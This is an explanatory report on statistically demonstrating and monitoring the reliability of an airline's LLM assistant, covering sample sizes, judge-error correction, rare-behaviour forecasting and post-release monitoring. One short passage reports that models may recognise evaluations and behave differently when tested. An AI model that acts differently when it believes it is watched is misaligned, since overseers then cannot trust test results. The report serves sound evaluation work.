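The airline also expects a costly error in only 1 answer in 500, whereas more than half the cases in the three studies with a known starting rate contained an error without the added checks. Reviewers may miss a larger share of errors when errors are as rare as the airline expects.

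The airline could copy the design of the social science experiment, using stored requests with known errors. One group of staff would review answers without seeing the judge's verdict, and another would review similar answers with it. The judge and the reviewers need to be tested together because a reviewer who sees that the judge has approved an answer may read it less carefully.

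## Showing that the target is met and keeping it met

The airline needs its own evidence that its checks together keep costly errors below 1 in 14,000. The amount of testing needed depends mainly on how rare the errors have to be.

### How many trials a claim needs

If each trial independently fails with probability p, then n trials all succeed with probability (1 − p)^n. At a failure rate of 1 in 1,000, the chance that 3,000 trials all succeed is about 5%. A tester who sees 3,000 trials without a failure can therefore claim with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1 in 1,000. Showing that the rate is below p takes about 3/p trials without a failure for 95% confidence, or about 4.6/p for 99%.

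Each failure during the test raises the number of trials needed for 95% confidence:

| Failures seen | Below 1 in 100 | Below 1 in 1,000 | Below 1 in 14,000 | Below 1 in 7 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 300 | 3,000 | 42,000 | 21 million |
| 1 | 470 | 4,700 | 66,000 | 33 million |
| 2 | 630 | 6,300 | 88,000 | 44 million |
| 5 | 1,050 | 10,500 | 147,000 | 74 million |

Staff would need 2,800 hours to mark 42,000 answers at four minutes each. The airline would need almost 29 years to receive 21 million requests.

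The tester has to choose a row before starting. Suppose the tester plans 3,000 trials but would extend the test to 4,700 after one failure. A system that fails exactly 1 time in 1,000 would pass nearly 8% of the time instead of 5%, and further extensions would raise the pass rate further.

Systems that meet the target often fail the shortest test, which requires 3,000 trials without a failure. A system that fails 1 time in 2,000, half the permitted rate, passes only 22% of the time. To give that system an 80% chance of passing, the tester would need to run about 19,400 trials and allow up to 12 failures. A system that fails 1 time in 10,000 passes the short test 74% of the time, so a wide safety margin greatly reduces the testing needed.

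### Why testing alone cannot show very low rates

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli calculated how long it would take to test software that is allowed a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. Testers running 10,000 copies at once would wait an average of 114 years for the first failure.

Fixing bugs and extrapolating the improvement doesn't solve the problem. In one experimental program, the failure rate per input fell from 98% after the first bug fix to 0.08% after the sixth. If that trend continued, the program would reach the target after 23 fixes, but finding the 23rd bug alone would take about 340,000 years.

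Littlewood and Strigini also argue in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993) that the requirements for the most critical software are often at or beyond the limit of what engineers can demonstrate. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the IEC 61508 standard recommends statistical testing, with the caveat that such testing can hardly ever demonstrate extremely high reliability.

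Butler and Finelli allow one exception, for systems that receive few inputs in service and run quickly in tests. If the software in their example received one input a day and each test took a tenth of a second, the expected wait would fall to 1.3 years. They add that the tester has to decide whether each result is right, which often takes longer than running the program. Judging the results is usually the part of testing an LLM application that takes the most effort.

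Exact validators help because software can mark their results. The airline could use this for its strictest limit, which allows the assistant to show a customer someone else's booking about once in 7 million requests:

1. Staff test the assistant on 3,000 varied requests. If it never tries to open another customer's booking, such attempts occur in fewer than 1 in 1,000 requests.
2. Software sends the booking system 21,000 requests that it should refuse. If it refuses them all, it lets through fewer than 1 in 7,000.

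Multiplying the two limits gives 1 in 7 million. The result is valid if the 21,000 requests resemble the attempts the assistant would make. Each limit has 95% confidence, so both hold with at least 90% confidence. A proof that the booking system refuses every such request could replace the second test, although the airline would still need to check the proof's specification and assumptions.

Limiting the harm can make the target easier to meet. Suppose the airline emails the customer an hour before carrying out each cancellation. If nine in ten customers notice a mistake in time to stop it, the assistant can start ten times as many wrong cancellations without exceeding the limit.

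### Choosing the test cases

The sample sizes in the table assume independent trials, but test cases often resemble each other. Suppose a tester makes 3,000 cases by wording each of 300 questions in ten ways. If failures on different wordings of a question have a correlation of 0.5, the formula for the effective number of votes in a panel of judges gives about 545 effective trials. A run with no failures would then support an upper limit on the failure rate of only about 1 in 180.

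The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) recommends deciding which set of questions an accuracy figure describes. NIST's *New Report* (2026) distinguishes accuracy on a benchmark's own questions from accuracy on the larger set of similar questions. Accuracy on the larger set has a wider confidence interval because the benchmark contains only some of those questions. A builder almost always needs the figure for the larger set, since customers won't repeat the test questions.

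NIST also recommends a statistical model that separates variation between questions from variation between repeated answers to the same question. A group of LLMs averaged about 83% on two tasks, one about simple tables and one about logical arguments. On the table task, their answers to each question were more consistent, but their results varied more between questions, so a tester would learn more from new questions than from repeating the old ones.

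The test cases also have to match what customers ask. If group bookings make up 5% of real requests and the assistant gets 1 in 50 of them wrong, those errors alone produce an error rate of 1 in 1,000 across all requests. A test without group bookings would miss them all. Staff can add rare, dangerous cases to a sample of real requests, but they should report the results for those cases separately.

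Models may also behave differently when they detect a test. The NIST report *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) mentions cases of models recognising evaluations. Test requests should therefore look like real ones and reach the assistant through the same software.

### Correcting for an imperfect judge

Testers often save time by having a model judge count the errors, but the share of outputs it flags is not the error rate. Suppose a judge flags 5% of outputs. Earlier tests showed that it catches 80% of errors and clears 97% of correct outputs, so it wrongly flags the other 3%. Then

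share flagged = 0.80 × error rate + 0.03 × (1 − error rate)

Solving this for the error rate gives

error rate = (0.05 − 0.03) / (0.80 − 0.03) = 2.6%

Out of 10,000 outputs, about 260 are wrong, and the judge flags 208 of them. It also flags 292 of the 9,740 correct ones, so more than half of its 500 flags are false alarms.

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978, and epidemiologists use it to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) applies it to model judges and adds a confidence interval. The uncertainty in the judge's own two rates can be large, and the interval has to include it. The error rate would be 1.3% if the judge actually cleared 96% of correct outputs, and 3.8% if it cleared 98%. If staff measured the judge on 100 wrong and 500 correct outputs, the 95% interval for the error rate would run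 from about 0.6% to 4.6%.

The correction becomes less precise as the judge gets worse. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) explains that the variance of the estimate grows as 1/J², where J is the sum of the judge's two rates minus 1. Here J is 0.80 + 0.97 − 1 = 0.77. Halving J would roughly quadruple the variance.

It also warns against using one set of measurements of the judge's accuracy to compare two models. Suppose the airline updates its assistant and the error rate stays at 2.6%, but the judge now clears 98% of correct answers because it is biased toward the new style. The judge flags 4.0% of outputs. Correcting with the old figure of 97% gives an estimated error rate of 1.3%, so the airline would think the update had halved its errors.

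The correction helps little when errors are very rare. If one answer in 14,000 contained a costly error, this judge would raise about 420 false alarms for every real error. A small mistake in its measured false alarm rate would affect the corrected estimate more than all the real errors together. Staff would have to read the flagged answers and a random sample of the others.

### Forecasting failures that a test is too small to show

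A test usually records whether each answer was right, but not how close the model came to giving a wrong one. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, most of them at Anthropic, use that missing information to predict failures in a larger set of requests:

1. For each test request, estimate the probability p that the model produces the unwanted behaviour. The tester can run the request many times or, for a specific text, calculate its probability from the model's token probabilities.
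2. Take the ten requests with the highest probabilities and convert each to a score, −ln(−ln p).
3. Plot these scores against the logarithm of how rare such a score is in the test. For many kinds of data, the extreme values fall close to a straight line.
4. Extend the line to predict the highest probability in a set of, say, 100,000 requests.

The main experiment covered requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. Jones and colleagues used 100 to 1,000 requests to forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 requests. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when they used 900 requests to forecast for 90,000 requests. The forecast was too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the requests.

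Most of these forecasts predicted the probability of one exact text. In a smaller experiment, the researchers sampled whole answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and looked for a keyword that indicated useful instructions. Their predictions of whether the keyword's highest probability would exceed one half were correct 75% of the time.

An uncertainty factor of ten is too large to prove that the airline meets its limit, because when the forecast is 1 in 14,000, the true rate could be 1 in 1,400. The researchers also assumed that the later requests came from the same source as the test requests, so the forecasts do not cover new customers or new ways of using the system.

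The method is still useful for finding weak points before customers do. If the assistant gives a wrong refund deadline in 3 of 100 runs, asking the question once in testing will probably miss the error. Repeated runs would reveal it, and the forecast would give a rough idea of how much worse the worst question in a month's traffic might be. This is practical mainly where software can mark the answers, since 1,000 questions with 100 runs each produce 100,000 answers.

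### Reporting the result

NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* introduces a draft guide from January 2026. The guide's voluntary practices cover choosing objectives and benchmarks, running the evaluation, and analysing and reporting the results. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), by researchers from the agent reliability project described earlier, supports the guide's advice to qualify claims and to publish results for individual test items.

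The Princeton researchers want NIST to go further and make the repeated runs, reworded requests and simulated tool failures from their study standard in tests. They also recommend stating whether a result is meant for a system that a person supervises or one that acts alone. An agent with 90% accuracy might be good enough for the first use but not the second.

They also recommend keeping full records of each run. When they used an LLM to check agents' records on τ-bench, the most common violations for all models were incorrect charges or refunds. This is probably the most important result for an airline, but an accuracy score would not have shown it.

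NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026) is a broader draft framework for testing, evaluation, verification and validation (TEVV). It helps organisations design a set of tests around their own objectives. That suits applications such as the airline's, which have no standard benchmark, but the airline still has to choose its own error limits and sample sizes.

Pan and colleagues suggest collecting the evidence in a reliability case, a written argument that the system meets its target. It covers the system's function, operating conditions, definition of failure, measurements, tests and monitoring, and when the evidence expires. They recommend writing it before the system gets more autonomy.

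### Counting failures after release

After release, the airline has to keep checking a random sample of delivered answers and divide the number of failures by the number of answers checked. Pan and colleagues use data on self-driving cars in California from December 2017 to November 2019 to show why the denominator matters. Waymo reported 224 cases in which a car left autonomous mode and Zoox reported 58, but Waymo's cars drove much further, so its rate was 0.083 per 1,000 miles, compared with 0.593 for Zoox.

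Failures also tend to cluster, which makes trends look more certain than they are. Waymo's monthly counts varied about twice as much as independent events would. Its rate seemed to fall by about 2% a month, but once Pan and colleagues allowed for the extra variation, they couldn't distinguish the trend from no change. The assistant's errors could cluster too, since one wrong fare rule can cause dozens of errors in a day.

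Even if staff checked many more than the 14 answers a day in the earlier example, they would be slow to detect a change. Suppose 1 delivered answer in 500 contains a costly error and staff check 700 answers a week. They would normally find one or two errors a week. If finding five or more in a week triggers an alarm, a false alarm will occur about every 70 weeks. If the error rate doubles, the alarm will take six or seven weeks on average, and by then customers will have received about 180 extra costly errors.

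The airline therefore also needs faster signals, even if they measure errors only indirectly:

- The share of answers that the exact checks reject. If this is normally 40 a day, a jump to 80 would stand out the same day.
- The number of requests that the assistant declines, and of answers that staff overrule.
- Tool errors and unusual sequences of tool calls.
- Answers to a fixed set of questions that software repeats every day. If these change while the documents and prompt stay the same, the supplier may have changed the model.

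Such a signal shows that something has changed, but staff have to read a larger sample to find out whether more answers are wrong.

Rao and colleagues found that many organisations lack the basics for this kind of monitoring. They drew on 87 papers and three workshops with about 200 outside experts and staff from more than ten federal agencies. Common problems included no reliable correct answers to compare outputs with, no performance baseline from before release, and logs scattered across systems. Participants also warned that users often ignore pop-up surveys or answer them only when they are unhappy. The airline can avoid some of these problems by recording its normal rates before launch and deciding which changes will trigger a review.

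### Recording incidents and testing again

Reliability engineers handle individual failures with a failure reporting, analysis and corrective action system (FRACAS). Each record should contain enough detail for someone to reconstruct what happened. For the airline, the record should include the request, the documents retrieved, the tool calls, the result of each check, any action staff took, and the versions of the model and prompt. Staff then add the severity, the cause and the fix.

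Pan and colleagues recommend comparing the failure rate before and after each fix. If 1 in 100 refund answers used an outdated fee before the fix, 300 answers without that error afterward would support a rate below 1 in 100. The airline should also add the original request to its test set to check that the fault does not return. But it should leave such requests out of its estimate of the overall error rate, because developers have already adjusted the system to pass them.

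A fix is itself a change, so it also calls for new tests. Pan and colleagues recommend documenting every change to the model, prompt, tools or workflow and retesting the parts it affects. The airline could use these rules:

| Change | What to test again |
|---|---|
| Model that writes the answers | Error rate, confidence threshold, and every check separately and together |
| Prompt | Error rate on the full test set, and the judge on a sample of the new answers |
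| Documents | Questions about the changed rules, after updating the expected answers |
| Tools or permissions | Whole tasks that use the tool, and requests that it should refuse |
| Judge or its prompt | The judge's two error rates, and how many errors get past all the checks |

Marking 3,000 answers takes 200 hours, so the airline can't run the full test after every small edit. It could group changes into a monthly release and ask the supplier to keep the model version fixed between releases.

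The airline could also run the old and new versions on the same 3,000 requests and have staff read only the answers that differ in meaning. If 8% differ, they read 240 pairs. Comparing these pairs shows whether the new version makes more errors than the old one, whose error rate the airline has already measured. If a change is too urgent to wait for the test, staff can review every answer the change affects until the results are ready.
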